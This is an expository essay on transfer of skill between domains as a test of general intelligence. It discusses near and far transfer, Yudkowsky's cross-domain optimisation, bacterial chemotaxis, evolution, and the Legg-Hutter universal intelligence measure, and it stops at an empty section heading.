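# Transfer of skill between domains as a test of general intelligence

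## What transfer of skill means

Transfer of learning, or transfer, is the effect of learning one task on how well someone performs or learns another. Psychologists have studied it since the start of the twentieth century, largely because schools depend on it to make what pupils learn from exercises and tests useful at home and at work. Transfer also matters to the study of intelligence. Many things succeed at only one kind of task, as bacteria do at surviving and IBM's computer Deep Blue did at chess, where it beat the world champion. One way to distinguish such success from a more general ability is to change the task and see whether any of the skill carries over.

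Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give two very different examples of transfer. In the first, someone who drives a car rents a lorry to move house. The steering wheel and gear lever trigger habits the driver has practised for years, and most of those habits also work in the lorry. In the second, a chess player tries to apply a principle from the game, such as control of the centre, to business or politics. An office doesn't resemble a chessboard, so the player must first work out what "the centre" of a market would be.

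A domain, such as chess or medical diagnosis, is a body of tasks that share knowledge, rules and kinds of feedback. Expertise is reliably high performance within a domain, and it depends on a large amount of knowledge specific to that domain. According to the view that Schunn and Anderson describe as the most prevalent in cognitive psychology, chess experts are strong because they have learned tens or hundreds of thousands of patterns of pieces. Those patterns are no use in running a business, so any skill that transfers from chess to business must be more abstract.

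Near transfer is transfer between closely similar tasks, such as from driving a car to driving a lorry. Far transfer is transfer between tasks with little in common on the surface, such as from chess to business strategy. *Cognitive training*, by Gobet and Sala, uses school subjects as examples. Studying algebra to get better at geometry would be near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese would be far transfer.

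Perkins and Salomon think their two examples involve different mechanisms. Low-road transfer, as they call it, happens when a new situation resembles an old one closely enough to trigger well-practised responses with little thought. High-road transfer takes effort because the person must deliberately abstract a principle from one setting and look for a place to use it in another. This can fail in many ways. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, divides the process into recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it accurately and applying it. The lorry driver recognises the wheel without trying, but the chess player may never notice that a pricing decision resembles anything in chess. If he doesn't, nothing transfers, however well he plays.

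### Three meanings of "general"

Someone who calls a person generally able might mean any of three things. The first is direct transfer, or using a skill already learned in a new domain immediately. The second is faster learning, or needing less practice or data in a new domain because of what one brings to it. The third is breadth, or doing well in many domains for whatever reason. These often, but not necessarily, occur together.

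Suppose a freight company needs someone to fill in at its customs desk. A newcomer to the desk gets one form in ten right on the first day and takes eight weeks to reach the required standard. Three clerks try the job.

Ana comes from invoicing and is good at spotting figures that do not add up. She gets four forms in ten right on her first morning. But most of what she still has to learn is the tariff code, where that skill does not help, so she needs the full eight weeks like everyone else. Invoicing is the only other job she can do. Ana therefore has direct transfer but neither of the other two things.

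Ben also comes from invoicing and has done no other work. He gets one form in ten right on his first day. But he keeps a list of his mistakes and looks for the rule behind each one, as he did in his old job, and he is up to standard in three weeks. Ben shows faster learning without a head start or breadth.

Chloe already does payroll, bookings, invoicing and stock control well. The company put her through a separate course for each, and each course took her as long as it takes anyone. When she starts at the customs desk, she gets one form in ten right and needs eight weeks to learn the work. She has coverage, which is breadth gained by preparing separately for each domain, without transfer.

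A manager who reads only the performance reviews will see that Chloe has done four jobs well and Ana and Ben one each, and will probably pick Chloe for the next unfamiliar post. The manager cannot tell from the reviews that this is a mistake, because Chloe would have earned the same four reviews whether she took a course for each job or learned one job and carried the skill over to the other three. To find out which happened, the manager has to know what training Chloe had, or else watch her in a job for which she had none and compare her with an ordinary newcomer. The comparison is needed because Ana's four forms in ten would show no transfer if newcomers also got four in ten. The more jobs Chloe has trained for, the harder it is to find one that is new to her.

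Real cases usually combine direct transfer, where old responses work straight away, with faster learning. Perkins and Salomon use the lorry to illustrate both: in one place they say that car drivers learn to drive it more quickly, and in another that the drivers' old responses work straight away. Whether a researcher finds transfer can depend on which of the two they look for. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* argues that the classic definition of transfer, giving an old response in a new setting, is too narrow and makes many cases look like failures. Its example is a finding by the anthropologist Jean Lave that educated adults did not use the methods of school arithmetic to compare prices while shopping. Lave concluded that transfer does not occur between school and everyday life. This conclusion follows from the classic definition, but the shoppers' schooling might still have helped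 them to find other methods or to learn them sooner.

Transfer can also be negative, when old learning harms new performance. Perkins and Salomon give the example of a language learner who carries over word order from a native tongue. They add that such problems occur mostly in the early stages, since people correct for them with experience. A test on the first day could therefore rank someone with relevant experience below a complete beginner, even if the beginner would be well behind a month later.

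### How far is far?

It is hard to say where near transfer ends and far transfer begins. In *No "far transfer"*, Fradera (2017) notes that learning to ride a BMX helps with a racing bike, then asks whether it would help with a motorbike, a unicycle or a helicopter. Perkins and Salomon concede that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions and do not imply any strict metric of closeness. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational psychology studies from 2003 to 2009, which found that many gave no conceptual definition of transfer.

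Gobet and Sala grant that their definition is qualitative and that some cases are ambiguous, but they hold that in most cases it is fairly easy to decide whether transfer is near or far. Their example is memory training with a "2-back" task, in which a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item two places earlier. Moving from there to a 3-back task is near transfer, and moving to an IQ test is far transfer. Their view seems right for these cases but is less convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs under fixed rules. Psychologists have built another version, in which three monsters pass crystal globes to one another under rules that are logically the same. People who have worked on one version usually do not see the connection with the other, although they can use it once somebody points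 it out. Perkins and Salomon say it is unclear whether this is near or far transfer. The answer depends on whether one measures distance by the puzzles' structure, which is nearly identical, or by their surface features, which are entirely different.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, proposed classifying cases of transfer on nine dimensions instead of a single scale from near to far. They argued that a century of dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". Three of the dimensions concern content, meaning what transfers, and the other six concern context, meaning when and where it transfers from and to.

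The first content dimension is what a person learned, which may be a fixed procedure, a way of representing a problem, or a general principle. The second is the measure of performance, which may be speed, accuracy, or the approach the person chooses. The third is the demand on memory, which is light when the person is told what to do and only has to do it, and heavy when the person must think of the right idea unprompted, see that it fits and then carry it out. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci expect transfer most when the person goes from a deep general principle to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and success needs little from memory.

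A case from *How People Learn*, a book from National Academies Press, shows why the scheme needs to treat content separately. After a huge amount of practice, a student could remember long strings of digits. He knew the winning times of famous races and used them to group the digits, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could again remember only about seven. Judged by setting alone, the letter task is about as close to the digit task as possible, but he had learned to turn digits into running times, which doesn't help with letters.

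The context dimensions are knowledge domain, place, time, purpose, social setting and modality (such as speech, writing or movement). A case of transfer can be near on some of these and far on others. The biology review gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory course and then, over the winter break, talks with a relative about whether an expected baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain is close and the gap in time is short, but the place and modality are quite different.

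Placing the lorry driver and the chess master on all nine takes some judgement, and the details of each case could change an entry or two.

| Dimension | Car to lorry | Chess to business strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What is learned | Procedures: steering, braking, changing gear | A principle: control the centre |
| How performance is measured | Accuracy: keeping in lane, stopping in time | Approach: which plans the player thinks of and prefers |
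| What must be remembered | Little, since the controls prompt the habit | A lot, since nothing prompts the principle |
| Knowledge domain | Near: same roads, same rules | Far: a closed game, then markets, staff and law |
| Place | Near: another cab | Far: from the board to the office |
| Time | Near for someone who drove yesterday | Often far: years may pass in between |
| Purpose | Near: to arrive safely | Far: to win a game, then to run a firm at a profit |
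| Social setting | Near: one person at the wheel | Far: one opponent, then colleagues, rivals and customers |
| Modality | Near: eyes, hands and feet | Far: moving pieces, then talk and documents |

The lorry driver's case is near on all six dimensions of context, while the chess master's is far on all of them and also relies heavily on memory. His transfer is easier in only one respect, which is that he has to carry over a principle, and a principle should transfer more easily than a procedure. If he fails in business, an observer cannot tell whether the cause was the unfamiliar subject, the years in between, having to work through other people, or his failure to think of the principle at all. Changing only one or two dimensions and holding the rest constant would be more informative.

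The scheme, however, has no units and no weights for combining its dimensions, so writers can judge the same distance differently. Wooldridge and colleagues (2014) quizzed students on one idea from a section of a textbook chapter on evolution and then tested them on another idea from the same section. The quiz did not help. The biology review explains the failure by saying that the two ideas were much farther apart in knowledge than the materials of a similar, successful experiment, in which students applied what they knew about bat wings to aeroplane design. Didau (2016), in *The trouble with transfer*, cites the same result as a failure of transfer "even between closely related topics". Both descriptions are defensible. But if a writer can call the distance large after seeing that transfer failed, the distance doesn't explain the failure, so a fair test has to fix the distance beforehand.

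The distance also depends on who judges it. Experts in physics sort problems by the principle that solves them, while novices tend to sort by surface features, so two problems can seem similar to a teacher but not to a pupil. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, which discusses work published by the psychologist Menendez in 2026, therefore separates measures of transfer that use experts' categories from those that use learners' own.

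Researchers also disagree about how small a change can count as transfer. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, define transfer as the productive use of prior learning in a novel context, and they exclude studies in which only the time or place changed because they consider those changes too minor. Barnett and Ceci treat time and place as dimensions of transfer like the others. They conclude from the variety of cases that a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided. Gobet and Sala do average across kinds of training, arguing that whether the kinds differ should be tested with data, and they report that far transfer is close to absent. Their method can detect any such differences, but their average covers only the distances that researchers happened to study.

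### The transfer test

General competence here means the ability to succeed, or quickly learn to succeed, in domains one was not prepared for. Its opposite, narrow success, is reliable success in one domain that gives no advantage in others. The transfer test measures the general competence of people or machines by how well they perform, or how fast they learn, in an unfamiliar domain. Ana would pass on performance and Ben on speed of learning, while Chloe would fail despite her good reviews.

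People disagree about whether Chloe deserves to fail. One view is that intelligence is success across domains, so the test measures it directly. Others hold that all success is specialised. If they are right, nobody has a general ability to measure, and a chess master who does badly in business has only shown that he did not train for business. A third group counts only results, whether they came by transfer or by coverage. They would call Chloe the most able of the three clerks, and consider her eight weeks at the customs desk worthwhile because she ended up doing a fifth job well.

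## The case that intelligence is success across domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued in 2008 that intelligence is the ability to get results across domains. He gave the example of bees, which are good at building hives, and beavers, which are good at building dams. Neither animal can do the other's job, but a person who has watched both can borrow from each and build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger.

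Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". *What is Intelligence?* (2013) also uses it as a working definition. That paper comes from MIRI, a Californian institute co-founded by Yudkowsky that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Optimisation here means steering events towards preferred outcomes that would be unlikely to come about by chance. Yudkowsky measures it in bits, and the number of bits is higher when a smaller share of the possible outcomes would have been as good. "Cross-domain" means that the ability still works when the domain changes, and "efficient" means that it doesn't use enormous amounts of time, energy or trial and error.

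Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But Yudkowsky says that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. Deep Blue could not have stopped him, because the hundreds of millions of moves it examined each second were all chess moves.

Unlike a falling rock, a tiger responds to what a person does. It follows him if he runs and waits under the tree if he climbs one. But a person with time to prepare can leave out poisoned meat, and the tiger's hunting skill doesn't help it.

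In each of these cases, the narrow system's responses suit the conditions under which breeding, programming or practice produced them. If those conditions change in a way that matters, the system keeps giving the same responses, which are then right only by luck. A narrow system that wins under the original conditions is therefore vulnerable to an opponent who can act in other domains, because that opponent can look for such a change and bring it about, perhaps with very little effort.

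A general mind can still lose to a narrow one. Yudkowsky grants that a naked person in a pit with a tiger is in trouble. The person needs time to prepare, much as Ben needed his three weeks at the customs desk.

People have blind spots too. Investors buy worthless securities during a bubble, which looks much like a tiger taking bait. Yudkowsky answers that the investor could work out what the seller is doing and fight back, while the tiger doesn't know that poisoning exists. That seems right, but it makes generality a matter of degree. The bee and tiger examples illustrate what narrowness is, but they are poor evidence of how narrow animals are, because real animals are somewhat less rigid. Bumblebees in a laboratory, for example, have learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar water, a task unrelated to building hives.

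The view doesn't require humans to be perfectly general. The no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics imply that no mind could do well in every conceivable universe. A later statement of the view, *General intelligence*, adds that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. It claims that people, unlike other animals, can master a huge variety of things they weren't born able to do, such as working out special relativity or engineering a skyscraper.

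### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good example of narrow success because biologists understand its search for food almost molecule by molecule. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims with several thin filaments, called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run, for about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second before starting another run in a largely random direction.

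The cell can't turn towards food because it has no control over where it points after a tumble. It is also too short to detect a useful difference in concentration between its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. Receptors on its surface bind certain nutrients, such as the amino acid aspartate. As more of the nutrient binds, the cell makes less of the internal signal that switches the motors to clockwise, so it tumbles less often and its runs last longer. A slower reaction then resets the receptors until the cell tumbles at its usual rate again. The length of a run therefore depends on whether the concentration has risen over the last few seconds, and hardly at all on how high it is.

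Suppose a cell swims 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last two seconds when the concentration is rising and one second when it isn't. After one run towards the food and one run away from it, the cell has moved 40 micrometres closer and 20 back, a gain of 20. Real runs vary in length and point in every direction, but the same bias carries the cell towards food on average. In the early 1970s biologists confirmed that bacteria compare concentrations over time by suddenly mixing a close relative of *E. coli* into a stronger, uniform solution. No direction was better than any other, yet for a while the bacteria swam straight ahead as if they were getting closer to food.

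This method, called chemotaxis, works without a map, and without any memory of what happened a minute ago, because the bacterium's surroundings are regular in several ways. Dissolved food spreads out smoothly from its source, so a recent rise in concentration means there is probably more food farther on. The gradient also lasts longer than the few seconds over which the cell compares concentrations. And the substances that the cell's receptors bind were usually good for its ancestors.

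If any of these facts stops being true, the cell can't detect the change. Chemists can make a compound that resembles aspartate closely enough to bind to the receptor but is useless as food, and *E. coli* still swims towards it. If someone mixes sugar with a poison for which the cell has no receptor, the cell will swim towards the sugar and die. Some substances that it could live on don't attract it. If the gradient leads into a dead end with the food behind a wall, the cell can get out only by a lucky series of tumbles.

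*E. coli* can do more than swim towards nutrients. It also swims away from some harmful chemicals, and when its glucose runs out it starts to make the enzymes for digesting lactose. But each of these is a separate response to a problem that its ancestors met many times, so the cell can handle only a few kinds of situation, and being able to digest lactose doesn't help it recognise a new poison.

Some biologists would object to calling this narrow, because they think bacteria have minds of a sort. *Do bacteria think?* (Wilkins, 2007) discusses Pamela Lyon's argument that the signals bacteria send each other amount to cognition, which she considers as basic to life as respiration. Wilkins replies that if the behaviour of some ants resembled baseball, it would be harmless to call it "ant baseball", but a mistake to draw conclusions about the ants from the official rules of baseball. He thinks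 bacteria don't solve problems or learn, but adjust to changes using machinery that evolved to do so. The transfer test doesn't require settling this dispute, because even if chemotaxis is cognition, it gives the cell no advantage in any other task.

### The cell, the lineage and natural selection

If someone gives the poisoned sugar to a billion *E. coli* instead of one, a few may happen to carry a mutation that makes them resistant. The rest die, the resistant ones multiply, and in a day or two the flask is full of bacteria that the poison can't kill. No cell has learned anything, since the survivors were already resistant and the others died without changing. But the lineage, the line of descent from parent to offspring, has changed to suit its new surroundings.

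Lineages of every kind change through natural selection. Zimmer (2013) explains in *Experimental Evolution And The False Solace of "They're Still Bacteria"* that Darwin saw it happens whenever individuals vary, some of the variations affect how many offspring they have, and the offspring inherit those variations.

Arguments about whether bacteria are clever often shift between different subjects, such as bacteria themselves and the lineages descended from them. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan did this when debating whether it is worth searching for alien civilisations (Mayr and Sagan, 1996, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*). Mayr said that bacteria and their relatives had never evolved "smartness". Sagan replied that they had, because they are our ancestors. Mayr meant the bacteria that stayed bacteria, while Sagan meant a lineage that began with bacteria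 and now includes people. Sagan's point is true, but it doesn't make any bacterium better able to deal with an unfamiliar problem.

A lineage can adapt to changes that would kill any one of its members, though it may take a very long time. In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* have lived in flasks with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which the species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations and trillions of cells, one population began to eat the citrate. *E. coli* already had a gene for taking in citrate, but it is normally off when oxygen is present. A geneticist who knew this could attach a different switch to the gene within weeks.

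### Is evolution intelligent?

Natural selection is a harder case for Yudkowsky's view than the bacterium, because it does work across domains. It produced the hive, the dam, chemotaxis and the human brain, and no person has done well at so many different things. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that selection is intelligent, because it is so wasteful. Selection can test a design only through organisms that live or die with it, while an engineer can rule out thousands of designs at once by thinking about what they have in common. He quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon as saying that one hour of a graduate student's work can achieve things that a billion years of evolution could not.

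There are reasons to include the word "efficient" in Yudkowsky's definition that have nothing to do with evolution, though a sceptic could suspect he added it to get rid of that awkward counterexample. MIRI concludes that if two agents are equally good at getting what they want but one needs far fewer resources, that one is acting more intelligently. The definition also needs a limit on resources to exclude blind search. A machine that tried every possible action until one worked would eventually succeed in any domain where mistakes were harmless. Without a limit, it would count as extremely intelligent, even though it understood nothing and was no quicker at its thousandth problem than at its first.

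That example suggests a closer connection between efficiency and transfer. Natural selection needs so many trials partly because success in one lineage rarely reduces the number needed in another. Beavers' genes for building dams are no use to bees. A person who knows about both dams and hives needs fewer attempts at the next structure, which is what faster learning means. Selection covers a vast range of domains, but mostly without transfer between them. The efficiency condition therefore measures, at least in part, the same thing as the transfer test, which makes it look much less ad hoc.

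Selection doesn't always have to start from scratch, however. Lineages often put old genes to new uses, and sexual reproduction combines useful mutations that arose in different ancestors. Bacteria can even pass genes to unrelated bacteria. *The Astrobiological Cat* (Slijepcevic, 2019) describes the microbiologist Sorin Sonea's idea of a planetary "free market" in genes, where a lineage that needs a particular gene can acquire it from another. Resistance to antibiotics does spread this way, but the idea is optimistic, since many lineages die out for lack of a gene that exists elsewhere. Yudkowsky describes evolution as design with zero intelligence. His own definition doesn't support that figure, because dividing a very large achievement by the enormous resources used gives a small number, not zero.

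Dividing ability by cost to measure intelligence has problems. If a supercomputer can reason like a nine-year-old, and a phone can reason like an eight-year-old for a thousandth of the cost, most people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. They treat intelligence as a kind of power and efficiency as a separate virtue.

It is also unclear which resources to count. Yudkowsky counts all the organisms that lived and died along the way as resources evolution used. But the geneticist with the citrate gene is using a brain that the same process took billions of years to produce, and she has spent twenty years learning what other people discovered. Yudkowsky warns against confusing levels here. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play chess as well as Deep Blue, so a maker's ability is different from the ability of what it makes. This is a good reply to someone who wants to credit evolution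 with human inventions, but it doesn't settle how much of what went into producing the brain should count toward the geneticist's total. If none of it counts, she is far more efficient than selection, and if all of it counts, she may not be more efficient at all until people have used such brains to solve a great many problems. Adding efficiency to the definition is principled, but how evolution rates under it depends on which resources are counted, which the definition doesn't specify.

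Another way to exclude evolution is to say that it isn't trying to do anything. Wilkins denies that natural selection involves any intelligence or problem solving, and holds that people read goals and purposes into it afterwards. He criticises Jonathan Schull, who argued in 1990 that populations are problem solvers and that their evolution is a kind of learning. MIRI's version of the definition refers to an agent's power to change the world according to its preferences, which seems to exclude selection because selection has no preferences. But MIRI also recommends the definition because it judges by external performance and ignores how the performance comes about. Judged from outside, a process that reliably produces organisms that are good at reproducing is hard to tell apart from one that prefers them. People who want to judge by performance therefore can't easily exclude evolution for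 lacking preferences, and have to argue from its efficiency instead.

### Billions of years of survival

Bacteria also illustrate an objection to the view as a whole. If intelligence is about getting results, survival is surely a result, and bacteria are far ahead of humans at it. Life began about 3.8 billion years ago and for the first 2 billion years consisted only of bacteria and similar cells. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, less than a ten-thousandth of the time since life began. Rubicondior (2026), a science blogger, reports that one group of ocean bacteria, SAR11, has about 10²⁸ living cells and makes up some 40 per cent of all bacterial cells in the sea. SAR11 became so successful partly by becoming narrower. It lost genes that it could live without, which reduces what each cell needs to survive in water with little food, though presumably it also limits the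 changes the cell can respond to.

Mayr used facts of this kind against Sagan, who had said that other things being equal "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr estimated that there may have been 50 billion species since life began, and that only one had enough intelligence to found a civilisation. He said all the others get along fine without it. He offered two possible explanations, that natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence, and that high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy. The second would explain its rarity just as well, even if intelligence were very useful to any species that acquired it. So the count of species shows that intelligence isn't necessary for survival, but not that it doesn't help.

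Slijepcevic, a biologist at Brunel University, goes further and counts the bacterial record as a sign of intelligence. He argues that bacteria together form a planetary superorganism that filled the atmosphere with oxygen, still regulates the carbon cycle and will almost certainly outlive us. He credits Mayr with the claim that stupidity is better than intelligence for long-term survival, because clever species invent things like nuclear weapons. In the debate, Mayr says only that civilisations are short-lived and that most organisms don't need intelligence.

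One reply is that the survivors may have been lucky. The novelist Peter Watts observes that a thousand years ago the dodo could have cited its own survival as proof of its superiority. He says evolution has no finishing line and so no winners, "only those who haven't yet lost." Where there are many competitors, some will win repeatedly by luck. If every battle were even, about one general in sixteen would win four in a row.

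Bacteria have survived every catastrophe in the history of life, in almost every habitat on the planet, and their numbers and variety explain this better than luck does. Slijepcevic puts their number at about 10³⁰, so whatever happens, some will probably be in the right place or have the right mutation. *The Futility of Intelligence* points out that explaining General Lee's victories by his intelligence is informative because it rules out overwhelming numbers, luck and better technology. Bacteria do succeed through overwhelming numbers, so their success tells us little about the ability of any one of them.

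The comparison is also lopsided because it sets an entire branch of life against one species. Many kinds of bacteria have presumably died out while bacteria as a group survived. And if we measure success by an unbroken line of descent, the human line is as old as that of any bacterium alive today.

The other reply is that survival and impact are different from steering. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* mentions the virus that shut down most human travel in 2020 without any notion of what humans are. Its impact was enormous, but it didn't close airports the way a government does when it wants them closed. A government that failed by one method could try another. A practical test for steering is therefore to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the system reaches it by a different one. *E. coli* passes in a small way, since it will find sugar from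 any starting point, but it fails once the sugar no longer comes with a gradient it can sense.

Asteroids show the difference on a larger scale. Bacteria have survived every asteroid that has hit the Earth but have never moved one. Sagan put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century, and argued that any civilisation that lasts long enough will have to learn to prevent one. Mayr thought it "totally unrealistic" that natural selection would produce this ability, since the survivors of an impact don't pass on any skill at electronics. He was probably right about selection, but people can learn without it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

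If survival is the only measure of success, bacteria arguably have a better record than humans, since they don't need to move asteroids to survive and humans may yet destroy themselves. This is compatible with the view that intelligence is success across domains, if the view is about an ability and not about who ends up ahead. It would be a problem for the stronger view that intelligent beings always succeed, which is like what some people say of rationality when they define it as winning, because a species can be good at achieving its goals and still end up in a nuclear war.

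## Three ways to measure general competence

The bee and the beaver differ so plainly from a person that nobody needs a score to compare them, but closer comparisons do need one. Yudkowsky's bits measure success in a single domain. Researchers have proposed three other measures for judging an agent (any person, animal or program that acts) across many domains. The first adds up the agent's successes, the second divides its skill by the practice it needed, and the third checks whether it misses easy tasks while solving hard ones.

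### Success in bits

The calculation that Yudkowsky (2008) sets out in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a ranking of outcomes by the agent's preferences and a way of counting the possible outcomes. One counts the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got, and divides by the total. The optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

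Suppose a driver has eight parcels to deliver and wants the shortest route. She can make the deliveries in 40,320 orders. If she picks the 630th shortest, one order in 64 is at least as good as hers, and she scores 6 bits, because 64 is 2 to the sixth power. The 315th shortest would score 7 bits, since each extra bit halves the share of orders that are at least as good. The best route scores 15.3 bits. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a result that only one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits.

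A single high score can be luck. A driver who delivers her parcels in a random order each day will still score 6 bits or more about one day in 64. The meaning of a score also depends on how well a real optimiser would do. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if any real optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance produces a score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

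*How to measure optimisation power* also describes the definition as not fully rigorous, because it is unclear what counts as a random try. For the driver, a random try might be any order of the addresses, or any order that a sensible person would consider, and the second choice gives her far fewer bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, uses a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the van's satnav already plans a good route, a driver who follows it adds almost nothing to the default.

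Bits from different domains are also hard to compare. With twenty parcels instead of eight, the best route scores 61 bits, so the maximum depends heavily on how many outcomes the domain has. Another of Yudkowsky's readers made this objection, and added that the score doesn't depend on the number of trials. A driver who tests a thousand routes on a computer gets the same score as one who picks the same route at a glance. In reply to a different comment, Yudkowsky said he doesn't equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain. His definition relies on the words "efficient" and "cross-domain" to cover what the bits leave out, but he offers no formula for either.

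### Adding up success in every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turns that definition into a mathematical formula for competence across domains.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but nobody tells it what earns reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The coins and the payout rule make up one environment.

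The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ tells us to add up over all of them. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
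- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which they call universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits all four numbers and makes the next one 58, but few people would call 58 the intelligent answer. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, and their greater weight will raise its score.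 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chess contributes little to the total because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed. This program takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it learns at least some of the pattern in many simple environments.

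Nobody can calculate an exact score for a real agent, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to approximate it, for instance with a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter don't claim to know how people would rank. They think some learning algorithms might do as well as people or better over the full range of environments, because much of the human brain deals with information from human senses.

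### The specialist and the generalist

How much an agent's narrowness lowers its average score depends on how the environments are weighted. Suppose there are ten environments, and a specialist scores 20 in one and 0 in the other nine, while a generalist scores 5 in all ten. With equal weights, the specialist averages 2 and the generalist 5.

The generalist's average is 5 however we weight the environments. The specialist's average is 20 times its one good environment's share of the total weight, so it is higher than the generalist's when that share is more than a quarter.

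| Weight of the specialist's environment | Specialist's average | Generalist's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (equal weights) | 2 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 5 |

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity. In this example, the simplest could get half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on, with the last two splitting the remainder equally. A specialist in the simplest environment would then beat the generalist by 10 to 5, a specialist in the next simplest would tie, and a specialist in any of the other eight would lose. A specialist therefore scores high only if its environment is extremely simple, which seems a reasonable way to treat a chess computer.

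But how simple an environment is depends on the language in which its program is written. In a language with a single command for "set up a game of chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments. The language is that of the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In the earlier example of ten equally weighted environments, if a change of reference machine makes the program for the specialist's environment two bits shorter and leaves the rest alone, that environment then counts for four times as much as each of the others, or 4/13 of the total. The specialist now averages 6.2 and beats the generalist, although the abilities of both are unchanged.

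Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can completely overturn the ranking of agents. They describe an environment in which one choice of first move brings full reward forever and the other brings none. If this environment has 0.999 of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move.

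Leike and Hutter apply the same trick to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed and that gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same machine as AIXI does. To lower its score, they choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first move forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and agents that start differently score close to 1. They can also raise an agent's score. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest score available. That machine puts a lot of weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent acts as the chosen agent would, and gives no reward after it acts differently.

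Legg and Hutter had hoped that the choice of machine would have a limited effect, because a theorem shows that changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand. In sequence prediction, a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that has to act may never recover from a poor choice, because one early move can rule out all later reward, or because the agent never tries the action that would show it was wrong.

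These proofs rely on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. They may well be right in practice, since no one would choose a machine designed to give a high score to an agent that does nothing. But nobody has found a principled definition of a natural machine. One attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because no stable weighting of that kind exists.

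Equal weights aren't neutral. They favoured the generalist because of which ten environments were in the example. For every possible environment that rewards an agent for doing something, another rewards it for doing the opposite, so no agent scores higher than any other over the full set. Hibbard (2008) proved such a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure, and showed that the original measure is unbiased only with some constraint on the machine. Any single score for general competence therefore includes a judgement about which domains matter. A freight company that earns 40 per cent of its income from one desk has good reason to hire the specialist, who scores 8 against the generalist's 5 on the company's weights, but that score measures usefulness to the company rather than general competence.

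### Skill per unit of practice

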